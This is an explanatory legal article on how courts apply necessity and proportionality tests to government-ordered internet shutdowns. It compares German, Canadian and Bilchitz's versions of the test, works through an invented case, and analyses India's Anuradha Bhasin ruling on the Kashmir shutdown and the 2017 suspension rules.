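# Necessity and Proportionality Tests for Ordering Network Shutdowns

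## What is a network shutdown, and what do the tests of necessity and proportionality ask?

A network shutdown is the deliberate cutting, slowing or blocking of internet or phone service for a whole area, a population or a widely used platform. Governments order shutdowns during armed conflicts, protests and elections, and some do so during school exams. Most of the people who lose service have done nothing to prompt the order. Courts therefore tend to treat a shutdown as a limit on fundamental rights, especially free expression, and to assess it with a fixed sequence of questions called the proportionality test. One question, called necessity, is whether a milder measure would have been enough, and how strictly judges interpret it can decide the case.

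### Forms, orders and numbers

The bluntest form of shutdown is a total blackout, which cuts mobile data, fixed broadband and sometimes phone calls. *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors*, Justice Ramana's 2020 Indian Supreme Court ruling on the Kashmir shutdown, records that mobile networks, internet and landlines all stopped in the valley on 4 August 2019. A government can instead cut only mobile data and leave calls, text messages and fixed lines working, but this still takes most people offline where few homes have a fixed line. Throttling slows the connection until pictures and video no longer load. A platform block removes one service, such as a messaging app, and leaves the rest of the internet running.

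Shutdowns vary just as much in reach and length. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker lists a suspension of mobile and broadband service in one district of the Indian state of Odisha that lasted six days and 18 hours. It also lists a nationwide shutdown in Tanzania as people voted in October 2025.

Governments usually need the companies that run the networks to carry out the order. Under India's 2017 rules, for example, which Ramana sets out, the national or state home secretary signs a suspension order, which must include reasons. If that is not feasible, an authorised official of at least joint-secretary rank may sign, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent's rank sends the order to a designated contact at each operator, in writing or by secure electronic message. A Review Committee of senior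 officials must meet within five working days to check the order.

The operator's engineers use different methods for each form of shutdown. They can disable data service at the masts that cover an area, stop exchanging traffic with the rest of the internet, cap the speed of each connection, or drop traffic addressed to one platform. Platform blocks are incomplete because users can get round them with a virtual private network, software that carries their traffic through a server elsewhere.

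Some shutdowns are carried out without a network operator. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) describes airstrikes on telecommunications infrastructure, jamming devices and the seizure of satellite terminals. It attributes 18 of the 2025 shutdowns to perpetrators outside the affected country or territory. A test designed for written orders is of little use in these cases.

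Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and the KeepItOn coalition it works with recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in their annual count for 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together about half of the total, followed by Pakistan with 20, Russia with 19 and Iran with 11. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, while protests accounted for 64. Both groups campaign to end shutdowns. They rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, so they warn that they will have missed some cases. They count each incident once, whether it affects one township in Myanmar or a whole country, so the total shows how often governments and armies shut down networks but is a poor guide to how many people they disconnect.

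### The steps of the test

A court begins with legality. The restriction must rest on a clear, public law that gives the person who ordered it the power to do so. In Canada, a limit on a right that is not "prescribed by law" fails whatever its merits, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) that a regulation made under a statute is enough. The requirement matters for shutdowns because a government that denies one can hardly point to the law behind it. Discussing protests, Rosson and Anthonio report that authorities publicly acknowledged a shutdown in only 33% of cases.

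Next, the shutdown must have a legitimate aim, which is a purpose that the law accepts as a ground for restricting a right, such as public order or national security. Governments rarely have trouble naming one, so this step matters mainly when a court is willing to look behind the stated reason, for instance where it suspects that officials cut the network to hide what the police were doing.

Suitability, also called rational connection, requires that the measure can further its aim. This is a low bar. The Canadian court requires only a reasonable supposition that the limit may help, not proof that it will. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), a decision on Covid-19 restrictions, considers whether the legislature's forecast was tenable given what it knew at the time. A measure does not fail this test just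 because the forecast later turns out to be wrong. But the court added that the longer a measure based on an uncertain forecast stays in force, the less the legislature may rely on that forecast if it could have gathered better evidence. A government that has cut the internet for years without studying the results would struggle to meet that condition.

At the necessity step, the court asks whether a less restrictive measure would adequately serve the aim. If so, the government should have used it. Courts differ on how well the alternative must serve the aim.

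In the last step, balancing, the court weighs how much the measure advances its aim against the harm it does to rights. This step is needed because a measure can pass all the earlier ones and still do unacceptable harm. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German court, gives the example of a law that lets police shoot a person dead when nothing else will protect a piece of property. The aim is lawful, the shooting achieves it, and no milder means would, so a court can strike the law down only by weighing life against property.

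The burden of proof matters at every step, and judges differ on who bears it. In Canada, the government must establish each step. Ramana restates a similar Indian rule: a government that completely prohibits speech must justify the prohibition and explain why lesser alternatives would be inadequate. Some members of Israel's Supreme Court instead presumed that a statute was constitutional and required the challenger to show a specific, clear alternative that would fulfil its purpose with significantly less damage to the right. This burden is heavy for someone challenging a shutdown, because the government holds the police reports and the operators' technical records.

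### The German and Canadian versions

Under the German version of the necessity test, a measure is unnecessary only if a less intrusive alternative is equally effective. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that the alternative must be clearly established to be equally effective "in every respect", and that it may not shift greater burdens onto third parties or the general public. The court also shows the legislature deference on these matters, meaning it is willing to accept the government's judgement of the facts or of the risk. This deference narrows as the interference grows more severe and widens as the subject grows more complex.

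The 2021 result shows how permissive such a test is. The complainants challenged a federal law that restricted private meetings and imposed a night curfew wherever infections passed a threshold. The judges rejected the milder options, finding that masks and ventilation reduced infections less reliably than keeping people apart, and that rules for public places alone would have missed infections at home. The court conceded that triggering the restrictions in areas smaller than a whole city or district would have interfered less with people's rights, but held that this would have been less effective. An official who cuts off a district's network to calm one neighbourhood could use almost the same reasoning. The official would find it harder to claim the same latitude, because the German judges were reviewing an act of parliament that had been debated and published, and that expired after about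 ten weeks.

The Canadian version takes its name from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). It requires an aim important enough to warrant overriding a constitutional right, whereas the German test accepts any legitimate purpose. The measure must then impair the right "as little as possible". Ramana reads this as a large departure from the German approach because, on his account, *Oakes* drops the requirement that a less restrictive alternative be effective.

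The Canadian court's later reasoning does not support him. In the *Hutterian Brethren* case, Alberta had made a photograph compulsory for every driving licence, and members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that objects to photographs on religious grounds, asked for licences without one. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not match the government's measure exactly, but must still achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The alternative must therefore still be effective, though it can be somewhat less so than the original measure. She applied this test rather strictly. The colony argued that so few people would claim an exemption that the extra risk of identity theft would be low. She answered that anyone who argues this concedes some damage to the government's goal, so the argument does not help at this step. The Supreme Court upheld the rule,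 which two lower courts had found unconstitutional, but its majority was narrow, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies notes in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony (2009)*.

### Bilchitz's middle version

In *Necessity and proportionality*, the South African legal scholar David Bilchitz (2014) argues that a strict reading of necessity can prove either too strong or too weak. It is too strong because a judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, which is enough to defeat a sensible law. Bilchitz gives the example of mandatory health warnings on cigarette packets. A public advertising campaign might work better and would leave the manufacturers' packets alone, yet few people would want a court to strike down the warnings for that reason. Judges who foresee this problem tend to save the law by asking for less evidence or deferring to the legislature. Bilchitz objects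 that they then claim to apply a strict standard while hardly applying it.

It can also be too weak, because almost nothing is exactly as effective as the measure being challenged. The German court has been inconsistent on this point. It once struck down a ban on selling puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, reasoning that a label would protect them equally well. A ban prevents more confusion, since some shoppers never read labels. If the court had required the label to match the ban in every respect, as it required of alternatives in 2021, the ban would have stood. Bilchitz suspects that courts switch between the strict and the loose reading according to the result they want.

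His moderate version has four steps.

1. The court identifies all the feasible alternatives and says openly what it counts as feasible.
2. It keeps those that achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner, the phrase he takes from McLachlin.
3. It compares, approximately, how far the measure and each remaining alternative affect rights.
4. It judges overall whether the government's measure is the best of the feasible options, considering both how well each serves the aim and how much it harms rights.

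The first step is less technical than it looks. When South Africa's Constitutional Court considered the whipping of juvenile offenders, the state argued that it lacked the staff and buildings for other punishments. The judges examined that claim instead of accepting it, and found whipping unconstitutional. An operator's statement that it cannot block one app without cutting off everything would call for the same scrutiny.

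The last step brings some balancing into necessity, and the method has been criticised for this. Grimm criticises Canadian judges for the same habit. He thinks they deceive themselves when they make value judgements under a neutral-sounding heading, and that mixing the steps makes results less predictable. Bilchitz replies that no judge can keep values out of the comparison, and that the weighing here is narrower because it concerns only the differences between measures. India's Supreme Court sided with Bilchitz in its ruling on the Aadhaar identity scheme, where it combined the German stages with his approach. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), an article on European data protection law, calls the wider debate over the structure of proportionality far from settled.

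A dispute over Israel's separation barrier shows why the reading of the necessity step matters. Palestinian villagers proposed other routes that would have done less damage to their lives. The military said that those routes gave Israelis less security, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Since no alternative was equally effective, the chosen route passed the necessity step. The judges then rejected it at the balancing step, because accepting a little less security would have spared the villagers a great deal of harm. Bilchitz would have had the judges make this comparison at the necessity step. The villagers would have won under either approach, but under the court's approach they would have lost if the judges had treated balancing lightly. *Necessity or balancing* reports an experiment in which people making policy decisions protected rights more when they applied the necessity test than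 when they applied the balancing test. This gives some support to Bilchitz's concern for a working necessity step, but less to his particular formula, because the experiment did not compare the German and Canadian readings of that step.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a rumour that strangers are kidnapping children spreads through voice messages on one popular app in a town of 200,000 people. Over two evenings, crowds beat several outsiders, one of whom dies. Police expect 12 more attacks in the next 72 hours if they do nothing. Officials consider four measures, each to last those 72 hours.

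| Measure | People who lose service | What they lose | Attacks still expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official denials by text message and radio, with extra patrols | None | Nothing | 7 |
| Block on the one messaging app | 120,000 | That app | 4 |
| Cut of mobile data | 150,000 | All mobile internet; calls, texts and fixed broadband still work | 3 |
| Total blackout | 200,000 | Internet and phone service | 3 |

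The home secretary orders mobile data cut off. A statute gives her the power and she publishes the order with her reasons, so the shutdown passes the legality test. It would have failed that test if the local police chief had telephoned the operator instead. Her aim, to stop people being beaten to death, is legitimate and important enough to satisfy *Oakes*. The measure is suitable because she can reasonably expect it to prevent nine attacks.

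The total blackout would have failed the necessity test under every version, since it prevents no more attacks than cutting mobile data and takes far more away. The versions differ on the mobile data cut. Barak (2012), a former president of Israel's Supreme Court and a defender of the strict reading, compares necessity to a staircase that the lawmaker climbs from the lowest step, stopping once the purpose is achieved. On the strict German reading, the home secretary's order to cut mobile data passes, because the cut prevents four attacks and the milder options, the denials and the app block, prevent only three.

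A Canadian court would consider whether the app block achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. The block prevents eight attacks out of 12, so the answer would naturally be yes, and the shutdown order would fail. A judge who followed McLachlin's handling of the licence photographs might still uphold the order by reasoning that one more attack compromises the goal. The result depends largely on how the court words that goal, because "to prevent every attack that can be prevented" favours the shutdown and "to bring the violence down to a level that police can handle" favours the block.

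Under Bilchitz's steps, the judge lists all four measures, keeps at least the app block, the cut and the blackout, and must then directly compare preventing one further attack with cutting off all mobile internet for 150,000 people who would otherwise have lost at most one app. They would lose access to payments, maps, work and news, and perhaps to the official denials. Many judges would find the cut unnecessary, but some would not, because an attack can kill someone.

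If the order passes the necessity test, the judge must still weigh its benefits against its harms. A judge may well uphold it if they weigh all nine prevented attacks against three days without mobile data, but may strike it down if they follow the Israeli court's approach and weigh only the ninth attack against the extra disruption.

Two changes to the facts matter more than the choice of formula. First, suppose that the app block and the extra patrols together would leave three attacks. That combination would be an equally effective and milder option, so the shutdown seems to fail even in Germany, unless the government can show that the patrols place a greater burden on the public. The list of alternatives therefore has to include combinations. Second, in practice the numbers of attacks are rough guesses, and the difference between three and four is within the margin of error. On this evidence,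 the government loses if it must prove that the app block was inadequate, but the challenger loses if they must clearly establish that the block was equally effective.

### Limiting a right and suspending it

The discussion so far concerns limits on a right that remains in force. Human rights treaties also allow a state to suspend some of its obligations temporarily, which is called derogation. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this field, allows this only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" and that the state has officially proclaimed. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause. Under the Covenant, the state must also inform the other parties, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture. Measures taken under a derogation must still be necessary, because the state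 may go only as far as the situation strictly requires.

Governments often use the word "emergency" without formally suspending rights. The Telegraph Act, the statute behind India's 2017 rules, allows a suspension order in a "public emergency" or in the interest of public safety. Because this is a condition in an ordinary statute, an official who relies on it limits rights without suspending them. Ramana cites the treaty clauses only to show that the emergency must be serious. The German judges likewise held that pandemic curfews had to meet the ordinary standards for restricting fundamental rights in every respect, however grave the danger. In the invented town, two nights of beatings do not threaten the life of a nation, so the home secretary cannot rely on a derogation. Even after a valid proclamation, she would have to explain why blocking one app was not enough.

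## What did the Indian Supreme Court decide in Anuradha Bhasin?

On 10 January 2020, three judges of India's Supreme Court ruled that a government may suspend the internet only for a limited time, by a published order, and only where no less restrictive measure would be enough. The case concerned Jammu and Kashmir, where the authorities had cut off the internet more than five months earlier. The judges did not decide whether that shutdown met their standard, and they left it in place. Justice Ramana wrote for all three. Paragraph 152 in the court's signed copy is paragraph 163 in the SCC OnLine database, which numbers the same text differently.

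### The cut and the petitions

Until August 2019, the state of Jammu and Kashmir had special status under Article 370 of India's constitution. At the start of that month, its home department advised tourists and pilgrims to cut their stay short, and officials closed schools and offices. The total blackout of the Kashmir valley began on 4 August. The next day, a presidential order ended the state's special status by applying the whole Indian constitution to it. The same day, district magistrates restricted movement and public gatherings under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power to issue urgent orders against an expected danger.

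Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, put the number of people affected at 12.5 million. Both worked for the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, and were counsel for one of the parties. The area of the shutdown was in dispute. The Solicitor General, arguing for the government of Jammu and Kashmir, told the Court that the authorities had never restricted the internet in Jammu or Ladakh, the regions outside the valley. But Mukhopadhyay and Gupta cite an affidavit in which the same government said that similar restrictions applied there and only landlines still worked. The judges did not resolve the dispute.

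Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. She could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October, and after that she could publish only a shortened one. Ghulam Nabi Azad, a former chief minister of the state, brought a second petition because officials had stopped him from travelling to his constituency and he could not contact the people there. The petitioners asked the Court to quash the shutdown orders and restore every form of communication immediately.

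On 16 September, an earlier bench told the state to make "all endeavours" to restore normal life and to bring communications back, selectively if necessary and with healthcare first. This was subject to the "overriding consideration of national security" (paragraph 8), and the bench left the state to judge what security required. The final judgment has much the same structure.

### The orders that the government withheld

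The petitioners had never seen the orders they were challenging. At a hearing on 16 October, the Solicitor General claimed privilege over the orders, a right to withhold them from the petitioners, but offered to show them to the judges. The Court asked for an affidavit explaining the claim. The government then dropped the claim and produced a sample of the orders. It said producing all of them would be difficult because officials were withdrawing and changing many orders from day to day (paragraph 12).

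Ramana gives two reasons why a government must produce such orders. Free expression under Article 19 of the constitution includes a right to information (paragraph 15), and a government may not make law in secret (paragraph 16). He therefore concludes that when someone challenges a restriction on fundamental rights and the order is hard to obtain, the state should put all the relevant orders before the court on its own initiative (paragraph 17). To withhold anything, the state must claim a specific privilege or competing public interest in an affidavit. The court then decides whether that claim outweighs the petitioner's interest, and the state can black out sensitive passages that it has justified withholding.

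The judges said in paragraph 18 that, under this rule, difficulty did not excuse withholding the Kashmir orders. But they set no deadline for producing the remaining orders and no penalty for withholding them, and they decided the case using the sample of orders they had.

### What each side argued

The petitioners' best argument was that officials had used a milder measure before. Kapil Sibal, for Azad, cited orders in the state of Bihar, and in Jammu and Kashmir itself in 2017, that had blocked only social media sites. He argued that officials could have done the same again and had shown no need to cut landlines. He added that restrictions on this scale amounted to an undeclared state of emergency. Vrinda Grover, for Bhasin, said that the sample orders contained no reasons why the restrictions were necessary. Lawyers for other parties argued that the Court should judge the orders by the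 facts as they stood on 4 August, and that a "temporary" measure had already lasted more than 100 days.

The government relied on the region's history of terrorist violence, counting 71,038 incidents between 1990 and 2019, in which 14,038 civilians and 5,292 members of the security forces died (paragraph 35). Tushar Mehta, the Solicitor General, said that people outside India could use the internet to send targeted messages into Kashmir, that false news and fake images spread violence, and that militants could buy weapons on hidden websites. He argued that rulings on newspapers were a poor guide because newspapers carry messages in only one direction. The Attorney General, K. K. Venugopal, said that the authorities had taken similar steps in 2016 after the killing of a militant, and that it would have been foolish to take no precautions in 2019.

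Mehta replied that the authorities had tried selective blocking in 2017 and failed. Both sides therefore relied on the same episode. A total shutdown in 2019 was hard to call necessary if the 2017 block on social media had kept the peace tolerably well, but the government had a strong case if most users had got round the block within days. Operators' records from 2017 might have settled the matter, but the judgment mentions no evidence from either side about how well the block had worked.

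### Online speech and trade

Over several decades, the Supreme Court had applied the constitutional guarantee of free speech to newspapers, films on state television and the airwaves. Ramana extended it to the internet (paragraph 26). He also held that the right to carry on a trade or business covers trade over the internet, since some trades depend on it completely (paragraph 27). A government that cuts the network must therefore justify its order on one of the grounds the constitution lists for restricting speech, such as public order or the security of the state, and show that the restriction is reasonable.

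The judges expressed no view on whether there is a free-standing right to internet access, because no lawyer had argued for one (paragraph 28). Mukhopadhyay and Gupta nevertheless describe the ruling as recognising a "derivative" right of access, which exists because people need the internet to exercise other rights. The label makes little difference in a shutdown case, because cutting the network stops speech and trade either way.

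The judgment would not help a village that wanted the state to build it an internet connection. Paragraphs 20 and 21 treat all fundamental rights except the right to education as protections against interference, with no duty on the state to provide anything. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta object that the Court's earlier rulings on food and healthcare did impose such duties. They accept that the Kashmir case did not depend on whether the state had such a duty, because the network already existed and the government only had to stop blocking it.

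The petitioners argued that the power to "restrict" speech could never include a power to prohibit it completely. The judges held that it can, in a proper case, provided the government justifies the prohibition (paragraphs 32 and 33). They then surveyed American free speech cases from the Civil War to the aftermath of September 2001. They concluded that speech inciting imminent violence has no protection (paragraph 45), and that the power to restrict speech certainly exists, so the dispute is about its extent (paragraph 46). These precedents fit a shutdown badly because they mostly concern people whom the state punished for their own words or politics, whereas most of those who lost service in Kashmir had incited nobody.

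### The least restrictive measure

After reviewing the German, Canadian and Bilchitz versions of proportionality, Ramana sets out in paragraph 70 what the authorities must do before they issue any order that restricts fundamental rights. They must identify a legitimate goal and assess whether another measure could further it. Given the facts and circumstances, they may use "only the least restrictive measure". They must support the order with sufficient material, and a court must be able to review it. On a natural reading, a justification that government lawyers first prepare for a court hearing would not count, because the authorities must justify the order before they issue it.

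Paragraph 70 does not specify how effective the milder measure has to be. In paragraph 66, Ramana quotes the Aadhaar ruling's mixture of the German and Bilchitz tests without choosing between them. The home secretary and a challenger in the previous section's invented town could therefore still disagree about whether blocking the app would have been enough.

Paragraphs 71 and 72 are more useful to someone drafting or attacking an order. The area and length of a restriction must match what the emergency requires, and officials must consider the urgency of the danger, the stage of the emergency and the kind of restriction they are imposing. Paragraph 94 requires them to consider the stage before they use the power at all. Because emergencies change, a region-wide blackout might be defensible on the night of a constitutional upheaval, when nobody knows how people will react, but indefensible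 three months later under the same wording. In the part of the judgment on section 144, the judges add that a larger area or a longer duration needs a stronger justification (paragraph 133).

The state had opposed selective access because, it said, it lacked the technology to provide it. In paragraph 75, Ramana wrote that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time. However, the next sentence rejects only complete blocking that goes on "perpetually", so a government could still try to defend a short blackout by showing that nothing narrower was technically possible. But it would have to show that it had looked for a narrower option. In paragraph 102, the judges say that the state should have tried to find out whether it could block social media alone, though they drew no consequence from its failure to do so.

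### The 2017 rules, step by step

Before 2017, Indian governments usually cut the internet under section 144, a general power held by magistrates. The Gujarat High Court upheld one such block on mobile internet in 2015, and the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal at the outset the following February (paragraph 82). A separate statute allows the government to block particular websites, but Ramana makes clear that the government cannot use it to restrict the internet generally (paragraph 81). The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017), issued under the Telegraph Act of 1885, created a dedicated procedure. The Rules and the conditions in the Act work together as follows.

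1. The official must find a ground in section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act. There must be a public emergency or a public safety interest. The order must also be necessary or expedient for one of five purposes: India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence.
2. The home secretary or an authorised officer issues the order under the rules on signature, reasons and 24-hour confirmation described in the previous section, and the police pass it to the operators.
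3. A copy must reach the Review Committee by the next working day. The committee meets within five working days of the order and records whether it complied with section 5(2). The national committee consists of the Cabinet Secretary, who is the chairman, and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. A state committee consists of the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who may not be the home secretary.

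The judges made several of these steps stricter through interpretation. An authorised officer must give reasons for the shutdown and explain what unavoidable circumstance kept the home secretary from signing the order (paragraph 86). The home secretary must then consider the order independently, not confirm it as a formality, and take into account what has changed since the officer signed it (paragraph 87). The judges also applied an older principle that officials must use a drastic power in the prescribed way or not at all (paragraph 98).

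The Court gave less guidance on the first step, deciding whether there is a "public emergency". The Telegraph Act does not define the term, so the Court inferred its meaning from the surrounding words. The emergency must be serious and must relate to the purposes that the section lists, and whether one exists depends on the facts of each case (paragraphs 92 and 93). This leaves officials wide latitude. Peerzada, Sharma and Kannan argue more generally that the lack of a clear legal definition has encouraged discretionary censorship in India.

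The Review Committee is the weakest safeguard. Its members are all senior officials of the government that ordered the shutdown. Rule 2 requires them to record findings but does not expressly empower them to cancel an order. They may also meet after the shutdown has ended. If an official signs a 72-hour order on a Monday, service returns on Thursday, but the committee can lawfully wait until the following Monday to meet. Walia's *Government publishes rules for temporary suspension of telecommunication services* reports that the government published draft replacement rules in August 2024.

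### What the Court added

The 2017 rules did not require anyone to publish a suspension order. The Court required publication anyway, on the principle that a government must make available any order that affects people's lives, liberty or property (paragraph 96). Publication also matters because anyone affected can challenge a suspension order in a High Court (paragraph 97), and they cannot say what is wrong with an order they have not seen.

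The rules also set no maximum duration, although their title calls the suspension temporary. Ramana held in paragraph 100 that an indefinite suspension is impermissible. Until the legislature fills the gap, the Review Committee must review a continuing suspension within seven working days of its last review. Each time, it must consider whether the order is still proportionate and whether it complies with the Telegraph Act.

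The judges did not themselves set a maximum number of days for internet suspensions or forbid renewals. A government could therefore keep a region offline for months by issuing a series of short suspensions, each with an end date, unless a court found that the series had become disproportionate. The judges were stricter about section 144. A magistrate's order under that section expires after two months, a state government can extend it by no more than six months, and repeated orders are an abuse of power (paragraphs 108 and 140).

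Paragraph 152 collects the Court's conclusions. The first nine concern the internet, though the duty to publish covers section 144 orders as well.

| Direction | Content |
|---|---|
| (a) | The authorities must publish all orders in force and all future orders. |
| (b) | The constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, and any restriction must be proportionate. |
| (c) | An indefinite suspension is impermissible under the 2017 rules. |
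| (d) | A suspension must be proportionate and must not last longer than necessary. |
| (e) | Courts can review suspension orders by these standards. |
| (f) | The Review Committee must review each suspension within seven working days of the previous review. |
| (g) | The authorities must review all existing internet suspension orders "forthwith". |
| (h) | Orders that do not meet the standards must end, and any new order must meet them. |
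| (i) | Where the internet is unlikely to return immediately, the authorities must consider allowing government websites, limited e-banking, hospital services and other essential services. |

The remaining directions, (j) to (o), apply similar limits to section 144. A magistrate must state the material facts and use the least intrusive measure, and may not suppress legitimate opinion or the exercise of democratic rights.

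Direction (i) requires the authorities only to consider allowing hospitals and banks back online. Authorities that considered this and refused would comply with its wording, although someone could still challenge the refusal as disproportionate. Global Voices' *Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir unconstitutional* (2020) wrongly reported that the Court had ordered connections restored for all essential services. Its headline is also wrong, because the Court did not declare the ban unconstitutional.

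### Questions that the judges left open

The Court listed five questions at the start of its judgment (paragraph 10) but did not answer the third, which was whether the government's action in prohibiting internet access was valid.

The judges also did not rule on whether the 2017 rules are constitutional, because neither side had argued the point (paragraph 84). Mukhopadhyay and Gupta explain that the petitioners deliberately challenged how officials had used the power and left a challenge to the power itself for later. That choice made the case easier to win, but it also meant that the Court discussed the rules as a procedure to be improved and never asked whether officials should have such a power.

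Bhasin's claim about press freedom failed for lack of evidence. She argued that the restrictions on movement and communication had together stopped newspapers from working. The judges suggested that she could have shown this by proving that other publishers in the area had been unable to print, and the Solicitor General said that other newspapers had continued to appear (paragraph 151). An editor without telephone or internet service would have struggled to collect such proof during the blackout. The Court noted that she had since resumed publication and only reminded governments that they must respect press freedom at all times. It left open what causal link a claimant must prove (paragraph 149).

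Grover also argued that a shutdown order can affect the press only if it mentions the press, relying on a passage in the Telegraph Act that treats accredited journalists' messages separately. The Court answered in one sentence that she had cited no judgment to support this reading (paragraph 95).

### Why the internet stayed off

Of the eight orders before the Court, inspectors general of police had issued four, and the principal secretary of the state's home department had issued the other four to confirm them (paragraph 101). Ramana explains in paragraph 102 that the Court did not rule on their validity because the government had not produced all its orders, and it was unclear which were in force and which had been withdrawn. The Solicitor General said that the authorities were constantly reviewing the restrictions and had already lifted some, but that a danger to public safety remained.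 The judges felt unable to ignore this because the state had not fully informed them about local conditions. They therefore told the authorities to issue fresh orders under the new guidelines.

Much of this reasoning depends on gaps in the record that the government left. The Court said in paragraph 18 that the government's difficulty in producing the orders was no excuse, yet in paragraph 102 it treated the missing orders as a reason to deny the petitioners a ruling. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's own rule that the government must justify a complete prohibition. If the government bears that burden and withholds the documents, it should normally lose.

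The judges treated the secret evidence similarly. On 26 November, near the end of the hearings, the Solicitor General asked to show them confidential documents that the petitioners would not be allowed to see in full. Sibal replied that the Court could assume that such intelligence existed. The judges did so, and did not examine whether the intelligence was adequate (paragraph 135). That paragraph concerns the magistrates' orders under section 144, but nothing in the part on the internet indicates that the judges examined any security evidence there either.

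Sibal's concession spared his client an argument over documents that he could not read, but it also left the judges no reason to test them. Proportionality depends on what such documents contain. A report of planned attacks in one district might justify cutting off the internet there for a week, but it would not justify leaving a hospital in another district without internet in November. By presuming that the material existed, the judges could accept that there was some danger, but they could not tell whether it required a shutdown of that size and length.

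### Abdication or restraint

Mukhopadhyay and Gupta argue that the Court endorsed a rigorous test but then carried out no review. In earlier cases on preventive detention and anti-terrorism laws, judges had usually deferred to the government's view of the danger, but they had at least checked that the official had the legal power to act and had considered the relevant facts. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta argue that the Court did not make even these checks in the Kashmir case.

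The petitioners in Anuradha Bhasin objected that inspectors general of police had no power to sign suspension orders, because the home secretary had not authorised them under the 2017 rules and could not have done so. The judges mentioned who signed the orders but never answered the objection. They could have decided it from the rules and the officers' authorisations, without any intelligence reports, and they had just restated the principle that a drastic power must be used in the prescribed way or not at all. The government might have replied that the home department's confirmations fixed any defect. It could also have reissued the four orders with the right signature within a day, so a ruling for the petitioners on this point might not have restored the internet for long, but it would have made clear that an order is invalid if the wrong person signs it.

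The authors also criticise a sentence in paragraph 130 that cautions against "excessive utility of the proportionality doctrine" in national security matters. The Court doesn't explain the caution or say what standard should apply instead, and they fear that governments will use it as a loophole. The risk is real because a government can plead national security in most serious shutdown cases. But the sentence appears in the discussion of section 144, and the directions in paragraph 152 require every internet suspension to be proportionate, with no exception for security. A later court could reasonably give the directions more weight.

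A third criticism, from Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, is that the ruling let the government impose restrictions on the scale of an emergency without formally declaring one. India's constitution allows the government to suspend the enforcement of certain rights in court only after a formal declaration, which brings parliamentary scrutiny and damages the country's reputation. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta also say that the Court overlooked the need for an official proclamation when it cited the UN treaty on civil and political rights. This last point is weak, since Ramana quotes the treaty's words about a proclamation and uses the clause only to show how serious an emergency must be.

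The case for the Court's restraint rests mainly on the judgment itself. Its opening paragraphs describe the Court's task as the limited one of reconciling liberty with security, and leave the politics of the decision on Kashmir to "democratic forces". In the part on section 144, the judges add that the state is best placed to assess a threat to public peace (paragraph 132). They quote earlier rulings that courts should interfere with such an order only if it is patently illegal, exceeds the official's powers or was made with an ulterior motive (paragraph 128). The petitioners had not alleged bad faith (paragraph 137). The three judges, sitting in Delhi with incomplete information, also had reason to fear a mistake, because if they had restored the network and people had used it to organise killings, the harm would have been irreversible.

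*Between internet freedom and national integrity*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, argues that even this cautious ruling went too far and warns that the Court has tried to restrict the government's freedom to act. In an extreme situation, the article suggests, proportionality calculations might be meaningless, and a government might have to choose between losing control and disobeying the Court. This exaggerates what the ruling demands. The ruling allows a complete prohibition where lesser measures would be inadequate, and under the 2017 rules an authorised officer can act before the home secretary is available. An official facing sudden violence has to write down why the shutdown is needed and accept a prompt review.

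Judicial restraint is a sound reason for accepting an official's estimate of how dangerous a situation is. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta respond to the argument for restraint by citing Israel's separation-barrier case, in which the judges left military questions to the commanders but decided for themselves whether the harm to villagers was excessive. The Indian judges could have done the same. They needed no military expertise to ask who had signed an order, whether it gave reasons, whether anyone had tested a block on social media, or what five months offline had done to patients and traders.

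Sending the decision back to the authorities is also more defensible than the critics allow, because a court that lacks the facts can reasonably ask officials to decide again under the right test. The problem is that the judges left the old orders in force while the officials who had issued them carried out the review. The judges ordered the review "forthwith" but set no deadline, asked for no report and closed the case (paragraph 153). They could have ruled that every existing order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the home secretary reissued it with published reasons. The government would still have judged the danger, but any shutdown it failed to justify would have ended.

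The ruling had some immediate effect. On 14 January 2020, four days later, the administration allowed access to a list of approved websites over slow 2G mobile connections, while still banning social media and virtual private networks. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer who founded the Software Freedom Law Center India, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020) that the judgment had helped, but she called the relief "temporary and limited". The administration's order also weakened the government lawyer's claim that selective access was impossible, because officials were now attempting it, though this does not show how well the filter worked.

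The improvement was small for most people because the region had about 73 mobile internet subscribers for every fixed-line one. In May 2020, the Court declined to rule on the denial of 4G service and referred that question to a committee of officials. Restrictions continued until 5 February 2021, according to Mukhopadhyay's *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, a later summary of the article.

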